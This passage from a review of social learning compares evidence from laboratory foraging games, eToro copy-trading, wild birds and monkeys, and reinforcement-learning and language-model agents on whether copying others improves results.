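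Witt and colleagues first let simulated players using the four models compete, with the highest scorers leaving the most offspring. Social generalization took over the population whatever the starting mixture, and the noise it attributed to others' results settled at about 3.2 on average. When all players had identical grids and one was an expert, social generalization and value shaping tied. A click in this game reveals a tile's payoff almost exactly, so treating others' results as noisy is a response to differences between people. In a bandit where payoffs also depend on luck, a player would have a second reason to discount what others earned.

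Social generalization also fitted people's choices best in a first experiment with 128 participants, although it best described only 57 of them individually. The clearest sign was that after a teammate had done well on a tile, people became more likely to click that tile, and the increase was about twice as large for the tiles next to it. Value shaping predicts the first increase but not the second.

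In a second experiment, 132 people played eight rounds in which they could see their teammates' grids and eight in which they could not. The two kinds of round alternated, and groups differed in which they played first, so practice should have helped both equally. Players waited for each other in both, which removes the difference in pace that complicated Toyokawa and colleagues' comparison of groups with solitary players. Players scored higher when they could see their teammates' grids, and the average gain was about half the standard deviation of the individual gains. If the individual gains follow a bell curve, about 70% of players did better with teammates' grids in view and 30% did worse. Some of that 30% were probably unlucky, because eight rounds of each kind give only a rough measure of one person's gain.

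People could have gained more by trusting their teammates more. In the first experiment, the noise value that best fitted their choices was about 12.6, so when a teammate's reward differed from what they expected by 10 points, they moved their estimate by only 0.7 points. Those who trusted their teammates more scored higher, but trusting them completely would also have been a mistake.

Players also explored less in group rounds, and Witt and colleagues suggest that watching others partly replaced exploring. In their simulations, the same players earned more alone, too, when they explored less. Part of the gain may therefore have come from teammates keeping players from exploring too much, rather than from the tiles those teammates revealed.

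When the researchers cut the correlation between grids to about 0.1 and kept the instructions the same, the asocial model fitted the choices of 156 new participants best. People evidently noticed that their teammates' results had become almost useless. The researchers tested people only at the original correlation and this one, so the level at which people stop paying attention to teammates is unknown. In the simulations, social generalization remained the best strategy down to a correlation of about 0.2.

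### Searching or looking around

All four players' grids stayed on the screen throughout the group rounds, so checking on a teammate hardly interrupted a player's own search. In *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, Wu, Deffner and colleagues (2025) made watching others more disruptive by moving the search into Minecraft, a video game in which players walk through a world of blocks and see only what is in front of them.

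Each field held 400 pumpkins or watermelons, and a quarter of them contained a reward. Breaking one open took 2.25 seconds, so a player could open at most 53 in a two-minute round. A reward set off a blue splash that any player facing it could see. A splash was a good clue to nearby rewards in "smooth" fields, where rewards were clustered, but not in "random" fields. The 128 participants knew which kind of field they were in, and each played both kinds alone and in groups of four.

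To estimate how often players would seem to follow each other by chance, the researchers overlaid the tracks of four people who had each searched the same field alone, and analysed them as if the four had been together. They then counted how often one player moved off and another came after them. In random fields this happened about half as often in real groups as in the overlaid tracks, and players in real groups kept farther apart and saw less of each other. In smooth fields it happened much more often in real groups.

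A model of which block each player would open next gave similar results. In smooth fields, people were strongly drawn towards players they had just seen find a reward, but not towards players they had seen without one. In random fields the attraction was less than a third as strong, but it persisted even though following was useless there. Wu and colleagues suggest that the habit is hard to unlearn, or that people saw patterns in random rewards.

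The timing of rewards also showed that watching others hurt performance. Players in smooth fields tended to have more of the others in view just after a period of few rewards, and having more in view predicted fewer rewards one to two seconds later. The overlaid solo tracks showed the opposite pattern, so the arrangement of the rewards does not explain the loss. Players who did well soon had others near them, and rewards fell about 10 to 20 seconds after players drew close together, probably because they had emptied the patch.

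On average, people searched about as efficiently in groups as they did alone. Four people working on one field use up its 100 rewards faster than one person does, so the researchers adjusted each player's rate of finding rewards for how many were left. On the adjusted scale, clustering the rewards raised performance by 0.22, while playing in a group changed it by 0.002 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02). Because the adjustment removes the loss from sharing the field, people in groups may still have collected fewer rewards than they did alone.

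Both in groups and alone, players did well by responding to their own recent results. In smooth fields, the best scorers in groups were those whose attraction to successful players grew most as they went longer without a reward of their own. Among people playing alone, the best scorers were those who widened their search most when they were finding nothing. Scores did not depend on how much a player watched others, was watched, or led.

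These findings resemble Rogers's equilibrium, where copying brings no gain. Players in smooth group rounds even specialised, with some watching a great deal and others mostly being watched. But the resemblance could be a coincidence, since the experiment also made players compete for a limited supply of rewards, which Rogers's model does not include.

### Paid for the group's coins

Like free-riding, this kind of competition sets the individual against the group. Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024), in *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, tested whether paying people collectively reduces the conflict. They put 160 people, in groups of four, into a virtual courtyard 90 metres square with coins hidden underground. Each player carried a metal detector that lit up over a patch of coins. Each player on a patch dug up one coin every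 two seconds and could not leave until the patch was empty, when a new one appeared elsewhere. Other players facing that way could see the digging and come over to share the coins.

In two of the four 12-minute rounds the courtyard held five patches of 48 coins, and in the other two it held 15 patches of 16. In half of the groups, members earned money for their own coins, and in the other half they earned money for the average of all four members.

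If a player sees someone start digging 60 metres away, walking over takes 30 seconds. By then a patch of 16 coins has one left, while a patch of 48 has 33 left, of which the newcomer gets about half. Joining therefore benefits the player in the concentrated courtyard but rarely in the other one. It adds almost nothing to the group's total, because diggers stay until a patch is empty and the group collects 48 coins from every rich patch it finds, however many people dig. The newcomer takes coins that the finder would have dug up anyway, spends half a minute walking instead of searching, and ends up in the same corner as the finder when both resume the search.

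The results followed this logic. In the concentrated courtyard, people who joined others more often collected more coins, while groups with more people on each patch collected fewer. In the other courtyard, joining was bad for both individuals and groups. Theorists call this kind of situation a *producer-scrounger game*. *Utilizing social foraging as a framework to study decisions in groups* (Garg, Deng and Mobbs, 2026) describes its usual outcome as a balance between searching and joining, much like the one between Rogers's searchers and copiers.

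Group pay removes the incentive to join, because moving 16 coins from one member to another leaves the average unchanged. People paid individually collected about 8 fewer coins per round in the concentrated courtyard than in the other (90% interval 0.5 to 17), a loss of around 7%, estimated from the average bonus. People paid as a group did equally well in both courtyards.

In the courtyard where coins were concentrated, groups paid collectively pulled ahead of those paid individually only after about four minutes. They had a clear advantage, about 15 coins per round, only when they played that layout twice in a row. In the first round of the experiment, or just after the other layout, the two pay schemes gave similar results. Where coins were spread out, people paid individually did slightly better at first, but the difference then disappeared.

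Group pay may have worked by reducing copying, but counting how often people joined a patch where they had seen someone digging gives only weak evidence of this. In the concentrated courtyard, the rate was 6 percentage points higher under individual pay (interval −3 to 16). This count misses people who set off towards a digger but arrived too late. Deffner and colleagues therefore fitted a model that uses how straight a player walks, in which direction, and how fast the distance to a digger shrinks to infer, second by second, whether the player is searching alone or heading for someone else. By that measure, individual pay raised the chance of setting off towards a visible digger by 4 percentage points in the concentrated courtyard (interval 0.2 to 7).

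Collectively paid players also became more selective about which diggers they approached as a round went on. By the end, they mainly headed for diggers who were close and had few other players around them. Individually paid players showed no such trend.

Paying people to agree slowed groups' response to change in the experiment by Abofol and colleagues. Deffner and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study by Hung and Plott in which rewarding people for their group's accuracy reduced information cascades. A person who wants the group to be right has a reason to act on a private hint, because the others can then learn from it.

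Another 40 people searched the same courtyards alone and generally collected more coins than members of groups, even those with group pay. The solo searchers had no rivals for the patches, so the comparison mixes the effect of seeing others with the effect of competing with them. Separating the two would have required groups whose members shared a courtyard but could not see each other.

### A target that nobody uses up

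*Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* (Chirkov, Kurvers and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can still gain from watching others when they have to move and look around as they do in daily life, although the previous two experiments might suggest otherwise. Its 621 participants, alone or in groups of five, spent 15 minutes following an invisible circle that wandered around a large virtual crater. A player at the circle's centre earned 40 points per second, and players farther out earned less. The rewards did not run out, so one player's earnings did not reduce the others'.

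In some groups, a coloured beam above each player showed how much that player was earning. In others, players could see where their companions were but not how much they were earning. In a third set of groups, players could choose to display their earnings by giving up one point per second. The circle moved at either 40% or 80% of a player's speed.

| What group members could see | Slow circle: points gained over playing alone | Fast circle: points gained over playing alone |
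|---|---|---|
| Positions and earnings | 5,236 (3,374 to 7,130) | 1,710 (573 to 2,804) |
| Positions, and earnings if the player chose to show them | 3,138 (1,126 to 5,079) | −299 (−1,170 to 538) |
| Positions only | 1,287 (−791 to 3,366) | −835 (−1,654 to −36) |

The figures in brackets are 90% intervals, and the highest possible score was 36,000. With earnings visible, groups beat solitary players at both circle speeds. When players saw only positions, groups had no reliable gain with the slow circle and a small loss with the fast one.

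When earnings were visible and somebody found the circle, the others turned towards that player within about ten seconds and followed. Players also gave more weight to the position and direction of companions who were closer to the centre than they were. Without the beams, people could partly guess who was doing well if the circle was slow, but not if it was fast. Simulated players behaved similarly, and only those who followed others only when the others were doing better tracked the circle more accurately than a lone player.

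The researchers recruited for each condition in separate sessions, so the comparison with solitary players is slightly weaker than it would have been with full random assignment. They also excluded 175 of the 796 people who signed up, some because too many members of their group had technical problems or long idle spells. The differences when earnings were visible are large enough that neither issue seems likely to explain them.

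Chirkov and colleagues argue that groups need visible payoffs to benefit from social learning. This is convincing for their own game, where they varied only visibility. But visibility cannot fully explain why the two earlier experiments found no gain, because the splashes in Minecraft and the digging in the courtyard also showed who was succeeding. A more obvious difference is that players in those two games used up each other's rewards. There was no such competition in Chirkov and colleagues' game, or in the tile game, where groups did gain. Nobody has yet varied competition by itself in one of these virtual worlds.

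### What realism costs

In a virtual field, what players see depends on where they walk and which way they turn, so experimenters control it less than when they show people a count of others' choices. In the smooth Minecraft fields, for example, players near the middle of the group earned more, but it is unclear whether being there helped them or successful players attracted a crowd. The overlaid solo tracks rule out some explanations but cannot show which of these is true.

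Researchers also have to infer more, because a player may have someone in view without paying attention to them, and researchers cannot directly observe a player's decision to join a digger. Before their experiment, Deffner and colleagues tested a basic version of their model on simulated players whose intentions they knew, and it recovered those intentions reliably. They warn that realism is worthwhile only if it adds insight. In their experiment it added distance, which determines whether a discovery is still worth anything when the follower arrives.

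Several findings from simpler games hold despite these difficulties. People copy those who are doing well, as they did in the farming games where they could see yields, and they copy more when others' results are informative. Heavy copying helps individuals at the expense of the group when discoveries are rare and valuable.

The average gain is less robust. In the 30-armed bandit of Toyokawa and colleagues, a count of others' choices was enough to put groups well ahead of solitary players, but in the crater, seeing where others were standing was not enough. The bandit's payoffs never changed, so a popular option was one that several people had tried and kept. In the crater, the circle moved, so the position of someone chasing it may show only where it was a few seconds ago.

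## Evidence from traders and wild animals

Outside the laboratory, researchers do not assign who watches whom, so it is harder to tell whether copying helps. One of the best-documented cases is eToro, an online platform where users trade mainly currencies. They can see each other's trades and results, and can copy those trades with real money.

### Copying with real money

An eToro user can place an ordinary trade, which researchers call a *single trade*, or duplicate one of somebody else's trades, which they call a *copy trade*. The user can also set money aside to follow another trader, and the platform then repeats each of that trader's trades as a *mirror trade*. Because the platform records which trades are copies, researchers don't have to guess who copied whom.

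Choosing which trader to mirror resembles a bandit problem in which each trader is an arm. Unlike a gambler, the user can look up every trader's past returns without mirroring anyone first. Followers also don't use up the profitable opportunities they find, because their trades are tiny compared with the currency market.

Pan, Altshuler and Pentland (2012), in *Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, analysed 5.8 million trades from August 2010 to January 2012, including about 3 million single trades and 2.7 million mirror trades. The average trade lost 2.8% of the money in it, and only 16% of users made a profit. But in trades between the euro and the dollar, which made up most of the total, mirror trades earned a small average profit, while single and copy trades lost money. *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* (2014) also found that mirror trades did best on a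 social trading platform, but that copy trades lost even more than single trades.

Joseph, Riedl and colleagues (2025), in *When Influence Misleads*, reached the opposite conclusion about mirroring. They studied 164,634 eToro traders between April and October 2013, 73% of whom mirrored somebody. On average, those who mirrored lost 0.61% on their mirrored trades and 0.07% on the trades they chose themselves. Traders who never mirrored gained about 0.01%.

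Market conditions may have changed between the two periods, but the studies also average differently. Pan and colleagues averaged over trades, so a trader with 1,000 followers counts 1,000 times. If that trader has one lucky day, the data contain 1,000 profitable mirror trades, which their simple significance test treats as independent. Joseph and colleagues averaged over traders, which gives less weight to a few popular ones. The evidence that mirroring was profitable is therefore weaker than millions of independent trades would provide.

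Neither study measures the gain from social information. Traders who mirrored did worse than the others even on the trades they chose themselves, so weaker traders may have been more likely to mirror. Comparing each person's mirrored trades with the trades they chose themselves avoids that problem. But people may mirror when they don't trust their own judgement, and the trades they would have made alone at those times might have been worse than their usual ones.

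### Popular traders and lucky traders

It is clearer how eToro users choose whom to follow than whether following is profitable. Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, used a year of trading by 57,455 eToro users to predict how many new followers each trader would gain each day. In the rule that predicted best, a user picks a trader to consider with probability proportional to the trader's number of followers, then usually follows the trader if they have recently made money and usually doesn't if they haven't.

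Suppose that trader A has 300 followers and lost money yesterday, while trader B has 100 and made money. If users consider traders in proportion to their followers, then accept 60% of winners and 40% of losers, the new followers split 300 × 0.4 to 100 × 0.6. A gains twice as many as B despite the loss, because A started with three times as many followers.

Krafft and colleagues also tried raising the number of followers to a power, as in the fitted models of conformity. An exponent of 1 fitted best, so users copied each other's choice of trader in proportion to that trader's popularity, without conformity. The site let users sort traders by number of followers, which probably contributed to the pattern among the most popular traders.

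In theory, this rule can work well for a group. If everybody uses it, a trader's share of the followers comes to approximate the probability, given all past results, that this trader is the best. Krafft and colleagues' simulated groups did much better with an exponent of 1 than with slightly higher or lower values. But past success was informative in those simulations because one trader was always better than the rest, making money 60% to 80% of the time, against 50% for everybody else.

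Joseph and colleagues found that eToro traders' returns were uncorrelated over time, so past results did not predict future ones and may not have been a useful guide to whom to copy. A trader's popularity was only weakly correlated with returns over the previous 30 days, at 0.11 on average.

If past results don't predict future results, a ranking of traders by past results reflects only luck. Among 1,000 traders with no skill, each with an even chance of making a profit in any week, about 11 will have at least nine profitable weeks out of ten. They will lead any ranking by share of profitable weeks, one of the measures eToro displayed, and will attract many followers. Over the next ten weeks, they can expect five profitable weeks, like everyone else. A researcher who measured their returns only up to the day they gained their followers would wrongly conclude that the followers had identified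 skilled traders.

To avoid this error, a researcher has to look only at what happened afterwards. Pan and colleagues did this by simulating an investor who redistributed money every day among the leading traders. Following the five or ten traders with the best past returns was profitable, and so was following the five or ten with the most followers. With 50 traders, only the ranking by returns gave a reliable profit, and with 100 neither ranking did. A few traders may have had lasting skill in 2010 and 2011, with some of them among the most followed. Further down the list, the number of followers was unrelated to returns.

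Joseph and colleagues also found that people who often changed whom they mirrored outperformed people who rarely changed. In their simulations, groups earned more when users paid more attention to performance and less to popularity. However, the simulated traders had lasting good and bad spells, and following recent winners helps only if such spells last long enough to exploit.

### Alike without copying

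Most field data don't show who copied whom. If two neighbouring farmers both switch to a new crop, one may have copied the other, or both may have the same soil and have heard the same forecast. People also tend to choose to watch others like themselves, so similar behaviour among friends is weak evidence that they influence each other.

Investors may trade like the influencers they follow because they already have similar tastes. In *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, Hull and Qi studied investors in four Nordic countries who could follow financial influencers. Investors tended to choose influencers from their own country or with their own language, and those with high returns for the risk they took. Hull and Qi therefore used cases in which chance had matched influencers with followers. These influencers still changed what their followers bought and sold, which shared tastes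 cannot explain. Those changes could have made followers better or worse off, so influence alone does not show a gain.

Researchers have the most trouble determining what the copiers would have earned without copying. They can't use a solitary benchmark for currency traders, because nobody knows the statistics of the currency market. With wild animals, researchers can at least build the task themselves, so they know its statistics.

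### Great tits and the sliding door

Aplin, Farine and colleagues (2015), in *Experimentally induced innovations lead to persistent culture via conformity in wild birds*, studied great tits, small songbirds that feed in loose flocks in winter. They put puzzle boxes in eight areas of Wytham Woods in England. A bird could get a mealworm by sliding the box's door left or right. The researchers had first caught two males in each area. In five areas, they taught both males the same solution before releasing them. In the other three, they taught the males nothing.

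Over 20 days, an average of 75% of local birds solved the puzzle in areas with trained birds, compared with 9% to 53% in areas without them. This comparison comes closer to measuring a gain, in this case access to a favourite food, than any of the eToro studies. It probably understates the value of watching others, because birds in the other areas could also copy whichever bird solved the puzzle first.

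The birds mostly used the solution the trained birds had introduced, and birds new to the puzzle adopted the local majority's solution more often than its share alone would predict. Of 14 birds that moved to an area where the other solution was more common, 10 switched to it. Both solutions gave the same food, so the birds lost no food by following the majority.

In 2017, Aplin, Sheldon and McElreath made the established solution yield worse food than the alternative, so that following the majority became a disadvantage. Within 14 days, 49% of the birds had switched to the better solution, and younger birds switched faster. According to the summary in *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs* (Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin, 2024), the birds relied mostly on their own results and kept some tendency to follow the majority, but showed no sign of preferring to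 copy birds that got better food. Following the majority therefore slowed the switch without preventing it, whereas the simulated groups that combined heavy copying with strong conformity got stuck. It isn't known how quickly a bird feeding alone would have switched.

Chimento and colleagues then studied newcomers, using 144 wild-caught great tits in 18 aviary groups. In each group, one trained bird spread one solution. The researchers later swapped two birds between groups with opposite habits. For some swapped birds, the residents' solution now gave mealworms, while the solution they already used still gave the smaller buffalo worms, which they liked less. Some also moved to an aviary with different branches, pine instead of deciduous or the reverse.

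| What changed for the newcomers | Number of newcomers | Average share of choices that matched the residents' solution, over 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Trees and food | 9 | 89% |
| Food only | 5 | 84% |
| Trees only | 11 | 27% |
| Neither | 8 | 21% |

Newcomers mostly switched to the residents' solution when it gave them better food. They switched faster if the trees had changed too, choosing the residents' solution an estimated 90% of the time on the first day, compared with 50% when only the food had changed. According to a fitted learning model, the fast switch came mainly from watching which birds got the better food, and the slower one mainly from the newcomers' own trials. With nine birds in the first group and five in the second, the model's estimates are imprecise, and the range for the preference for copying birds that got better food includes zero (−0.26 to 1.83). No newcomers moved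 to an aviary without residents, so the experiment doesn't show how much sooner they found the mealworms by watching.

Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin (2021), in *Population turnover facilitates cultural selection for efficiency in birds*, found that gradually replacing the members of captive groups helped a more efficient solution spread. The new birds adopted the solution but did not discover it.

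### A hard fruit and a group of monkeys

Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017), in *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, gave a group of 25 wild capuchin monkeys in Costa Rica a fruit that was rare in their territory. A tough husk and stinging hairs protect its seeds, and wild capuchins new to the fruit cannot open it at first. A few adults had grown up in other groups and probably already knew how to open it. Over 75 days, 21 monkeys opened at least one fruit, and the researchers recorded seven techniques on 1,441 fruits.

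The researchers chose the fruit but did not set the payoffs, which depended on how long each technique took and how often it worked. Biting into the seam with the canine teeth took 71 seconds on average and opened the fruit 89% of the time. Biting the corners took 50 seconds but worked only 38% of the time. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the seam bite takes about 80 seconds per opened fruit and the corner bite about 130. One immigrant male introduced the seam bite, which became the group's most common technique. Two adults switched to it from other techniques. Younger juveniles never used it, probably because their mouths were too small.

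In a fitted model, the technique spread mainly because monkeys copied techniques that opened fruit quickly, and partly because they copied older animals. There was no conformity. The conformity exponent was 0.38, so a technique used on 80% of the fruits a monkey had seen others handle got only about 63% of the social influence, before accounting for payoffs. The estimate for copying by payoff was positive but uncertain (1.02, with a standard deviation of 0.84). Older monkeys were also better at opening the fruit, so copying elders would have looked much like copying success.

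There was no second group without knowledgeable adults, a common limitation in the wild. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* recommends fitted models of this kind for such cases because they can separate what an animal saw from what it experienced itself. They can't show what the animal would have eaten if it had seen nothing. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* used a similar model and found that wild vervet monkeys copied both successful and high-ranking animals.

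### Babblers that ignored the teacher

Another way to rule out mere similarity is to teach different groups different solutions, assigned at random. If each group then adopts its own teacher's solution, shared tastes can't explain the match. Aljadeff, Keynan and Lotem (2025), in *Complex dynamics of social learning in groups of wild Arabian babblers*, tried this with 12 groups of desert birds that live together all year. They trained one male in each group to get mealworms out of small wells, either by lifting covers of one colour or by pecking through covers of another. Of the 52 untrained birds, 44 learned to open covers, and 32 did so often enough for the analysis.

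The trained male's method did not affect which method the untrained birds learned. In eight of the 12 groups, they mostly used the opposite one. But the untrained birds within a group were far more alike in the method they used than expected by chance. When the researchers shuffled birds between imaginary groups 10,000 times, they almost never got groups as uniform as the real ones.

The order of events suggests an explanation. In four of the eight groups, an untrained bird discovered the other method before the trained male had used it. In three others, the trained male tried the other method before any other bird had learned. The rest of the group, sometimes including the trained male, then learned from whichever birds had succeeded early.

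Because the random assignment had no effect, the evidence for copying is again a correlation. Members of a group might share a natural inclination to lift or to peck, but Aljadeff and colleagues found that birds in the same group differed according to how often the trained male had used each method while they were foraging with him. A shared inclination doesn't explain that difference, although the birds could have influenced the trained male rather than the reverse. The researchers had no groups without a trained bird for comparison, and they analysed which method the babblers used rather than how much they ate.

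Copying could have left the babblers with less food, since the wells of the more popular kind emptied first. House sparrows did get less food by copying in an experiment described in *Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity*. Newcomers copied the flock's specialists and kept to the same kind of well for all eight sessions, although they had more success with another kind that fewer birds used. In an earlier study, where the task was easier to learn, newcomers moved to the better wells within four sessions.

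### Do the field and the laboratory agree?

Animals and people in the field behave in some ways like participants in laboratory games. The capuchins and vervets copied techniques that worked, just as players of the farming game copied higher-yielding crops. The great tits that woke up in an unfamiliar aviary relied on residents most at first, as did players who had just crossed the river in Deffner and colleagues' experiment.

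Conformity varied as much in the field as in the laboratory. Great tits learning the puzzle followed the majority disproportionately, eToro users followed it in proportion to its size, and capuchins paid extra attention to rare techniques. A capuchin had more to gain than a tit by looking beyond the majority, because the capuchins' techniques differed greatly in quality while the tits' two solutions were equally good.

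In the virtual crater, groups gained most when players could see what the others were earning. eToro's users could also see everyone's returns, but the best evidence on whether mirroring was profitable is contradictory. A player with high earnings in the crater was close to the target at that moment, and the target moved slowly enough for others to follow, whereas a currency trader's good month may be over before anyone copies the trades.

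## Experiments with artificial agents

Software agents can play the same game with and without others to watch, whereas a currency trader can't go through the same month again without seeing other traders. Researchers can also decide what the agents are able to do. In two early experiments, agents began with no tendency to copy, and the researchers tested whether training would produce one.

### Learning to copy

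In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2022) used the puzzle of 15 on/off switches from the network studies. One hundred agents ran the same neural network, and at each step every agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three others picked at random. They trained the network with *reinforcement learning*, which makes a choice more likely if a high payoff followed it.

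The agents first chose at random, then learned to copy the most common solution, and later the one with the highest payoff. In the final strategy, an agent copied its best neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried a random solution. This strategy's average payoff was 83.0, compared with 77.5 for the best of 12 hand-written rules, three of which never copied. Ha and Jeong interpret the random tries as long-term cooperation, because they rarely help the agent that makes them but give the others something to copy. The network was given the popularity and payoff rank of each solution as inputs, and it learned more slowly without them.

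Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents much less help. The agents moved around a grid and had to visit three identical tiles in a hidden order. The first visit always earned 1 point. After that, a correct visit earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.5. Skilled agents shared the grid, and each changed colour from red to blue as it earned points.

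Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning did not learn from these experts. In every training run, they ended up visiting one tile for the guaranteed point and then stopping. The method changes the network in proportion to the reward received, so an agent learns nothing from watching an expert if it earns no reward while doing so. Ndousse and colleagues then also trained the network to predict what it would see next, which requires some model of what the expert will do. Most of the agents trained this way eventually outscored the experts by free-riding. They waited while an expert found the right order and incurred the penalties, and then followed that expert.

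The agents did not learn to rely on experts when wrong tiles carried no penalty. Agents that always trained with experts got worse at playing alone. Switching to three-quarters solo training and one-quarter training with experts prevented this, and the resulting agent did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. However, those solitary agents had failed to learn the task at all. Ndousse and colleagues produced skilled agents by starting with a low penalty and raising it gradually, so the gain from watching experts would probably be smaller if measured against a lone learner trained that way.

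### One budget for thinking, watching and acting

A language model can copy a peer without special training, because it can read that the peer earned more. Jha and colleagues adapted the 2010 tournament to test whether such models gain from copying. Ten agents played a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds. The arms' average payoffs varied around a mean of 1, and the best of 25 such arms pays about 3.8 on average. In each round, an agent could look at one peer's previous arm and payoff before pulling an arm itself.

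An agent could look at a peer and still choose an arm in the same round, whereas in the tournament looking used up the turn. But looking did use *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Each agent could write up to 4,096 tokens per round to decide whether to look, choose a peer and choose an arm. Unused tokens expired, and an agent that ran out before naming an arm earned nothing.

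Because watching can change how many tokens a population uses, Jha and colleagues compare populations at equal cost:

gain at cost C = reward per agent with observation − reward per agent without it,

where both rewards come from the point at which the whole population has spent C tokens. The total includes every agent's tokens, so the cost of finding an arm counts once and each copier adds only the cost of looking and choosing.

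Suppose agents in both populations earn 2.8 points in round 100, but the population with observation has used two million tokens by then and the other has used one million. The fair comparison is at one million tokens. If the observing population had reached only round 50 by then and was earning 2.5 points, its gain at equal token use is −0.3 points.

Jha and colleagues first checked that copying could help agents in the game. They used the UCB rule, which favours arms with a high average payoff or few trials. In the social version, the agent applies this rule twice, first to choose between itself and its nine peers as a source of information, then to choose an arm. An agent that picks a peer gets two results in a round instead of one. Over 100 rounds, the social version earned 25.7 points more per agent than the solitary one (standard error 2.9), mainly because it found good arms sooner.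 The gain persisted when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and weakened when they changed every 10, although both versions knew when the changes happened.

Three language models then played on the same eight sets of arms. The table shows the effect of observation, with standard errors after the ± signs.

| Model | Reward per round, at equal tokens | Total reward over 100 rounds | Reward per token |
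|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −30% ± 13 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −42% ± 12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −52% ± 8 |

After correction for the number of comparisons, only GPT-OSS's fall in reward per token was statistically significant. No model clearly gained, but the experiment was too small to find a modest gain. By Jha and colleagues' formula, an experiment with eight sets of arms can reliably detect only differences of about 3.2 standard errors or more. For total reward, that is 65 points for Qwen, 87 for Ministral and 126 for GPT-OSS. The UCB agents gained 26 points, and the experiment would probably have missed an equal gain by a language model.

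### Good copies and missed turns

Jha and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS's losses to its agents converging on the good arms that others had found, so that they explored too little, as happens among the copiers in Rogers's model.

Qwen's main problem was instead missed turns. Its agents finished a pull in 98% of rounds when they played alone but in only 81% when they could observe others, because they used too many tokens deciding whether and whom to copy. Their total reward hardly changed, so the pulls they completed must have earned about a fifth more on average. Observing others seems to have improved their choices, but the missed turns offset the gain.

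Jha and colleagues tested both explanations by changing the rules for both solitary and social populations. The first change reserved half of each agent's tokens for the pull. Under this rule, Qwen's social agents completed about 20 percentage points more of their pulls. Qwen and Ministral agents earned slightly more with observation than without it, but not reliably, and GPT-OSS agents still earned less.

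The second change blocked observation in a random 15% of turns and made the agent pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS's social agents then used more arms, but observation again brought no reliable advantage. Ministral's results suggest one reason. Forced search raised its reward by about 1.0 point per round, from only about 1.25, when it played alone, but by 0.3 when it could observe. Solitary Ministral agents had evidently also been exploring far too little. In the social condition, forced search also made agents run out of tokens more often.

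Trying fewer arms does not always hurt. In a version with an unlimited number of arms, where similar arms had similar payoffs, all three models discovered fewer arms with observation. GPT-OSS nevertheless earned 0.82 points more per round with it (standard error 0.47). This gain is uncertain, and it shrank to almost nothing when payoffs changed every 25 rounds.

Another experiment found even stronger crowding in a larger model. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), 16 copies of GPT-OSS-120B played the search game that Mason and Watts had used with people. Over 15 rounds, each agent looked for the highest point on a hidden map and could see the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The agents moved next to a neighbour's previous position 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, the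 agents were two or three squares apart on average, while people were still about ten apart.

The agents that copied more did not earn much more. The correlation between an individual's copying and payoff was 0.25, compared with 0.69 for people and almost 0.9 for two programs that combined all the results they could see in a statistical model of the map. The agents also began badly, making 7,677 of their 7,680 first choices at the exact centre. Telling them in one added sentence to start at random raised the average payoff by 9 points out of 100, whereas changing the network changed it by less than 3. Even with that instruction, they found the peak in fewer games than the statistical programs did. The experiment by He and colleagues included no agents without neighbours, so it can't show whether watching neighbours helped on balance.

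Language models can also be poor at choosing whom to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated work to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. In most runs it committed to one peer within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, while a UCB rule found the better peer and kept checking the other.

### Instructions that agents can rewrite

In a second study, Jha and colleagues let agents copy and rewrite *skill files*, which are written instructions that a language model reads before doing a task. The agents answered requests with several constraints that a program could check, such as rules about format.

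Each population of five agents learned for 49 rounds. An agent began each round by revising one of its skills, retesting one, copying one from a peer or doing nothing, and then used a skill of its choice. All agents learned from the same 100 examples. Accuracy was the share of answers that met every constraint, measured on 200 other examples. The researchers used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, which had each gained about six percentage points in earlier tests by revising their own skills.

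With the same number of tokens, agents that could copy scored 0.1 points higher than solitary agents with GPT-OSS-120B (standard error 0.4) and 1.0 points higher with GLM (standard error 0.9). Neither difference was significant. GLM's agents copied in 8% of rounds and were ahead of solitary agents by 1.3 points on average during learning, but the solitary agents had mostly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS-120B's agents copied in 36% of rounds and used a third fewer tokens, partly because each new revision had to go through all 100 examples and a copied skill did not. They gained more points per token because revision has diminishing returns, so using fewer tokens raises the average gain per token.

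GLM's agents had mostly copied early, so the researchers tested whether early copying caused their faster start. They gave every agent exactly four chances to copy, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the whole period. With the chances spread out, GLM's agents finished 2.4 points higher than with early chances and 3.0 points higher than solitary agents. About a fifth of the files copied in the first ten rounds were still the original that everyone had started with, but by later rounds peers had produced files worth copying. GPT-OSS-120B's result went in the same direction but was much less certain.

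Agents built on each other's work. For 83% of the final skills for GPT-OSS-120B and 57% for GLM, one agent had copied another's revision and an agent had then revised it again. But the final skills of the five GPT-OSS-120B agents usually descended from a single first revision, whereas five agents working alone produced almost five separate families of skills.

The researchers replaced the model's decisions about when to copy with one of two simple rules, a UCB rule or a random choice between revising and copying a peer. Both used 76% to 78% fewer tokens than a solitary search program and finished within about one point of its accuracy. The UCB rule had no clear advantage over the random one, perhaps because copying had already made the peers' skills nearly equal. When the language models made the choice, they picked the peers at the top of the list more often. The list was always in the same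 order, so it isn't clear whether this was because of the peers themselves or their position.

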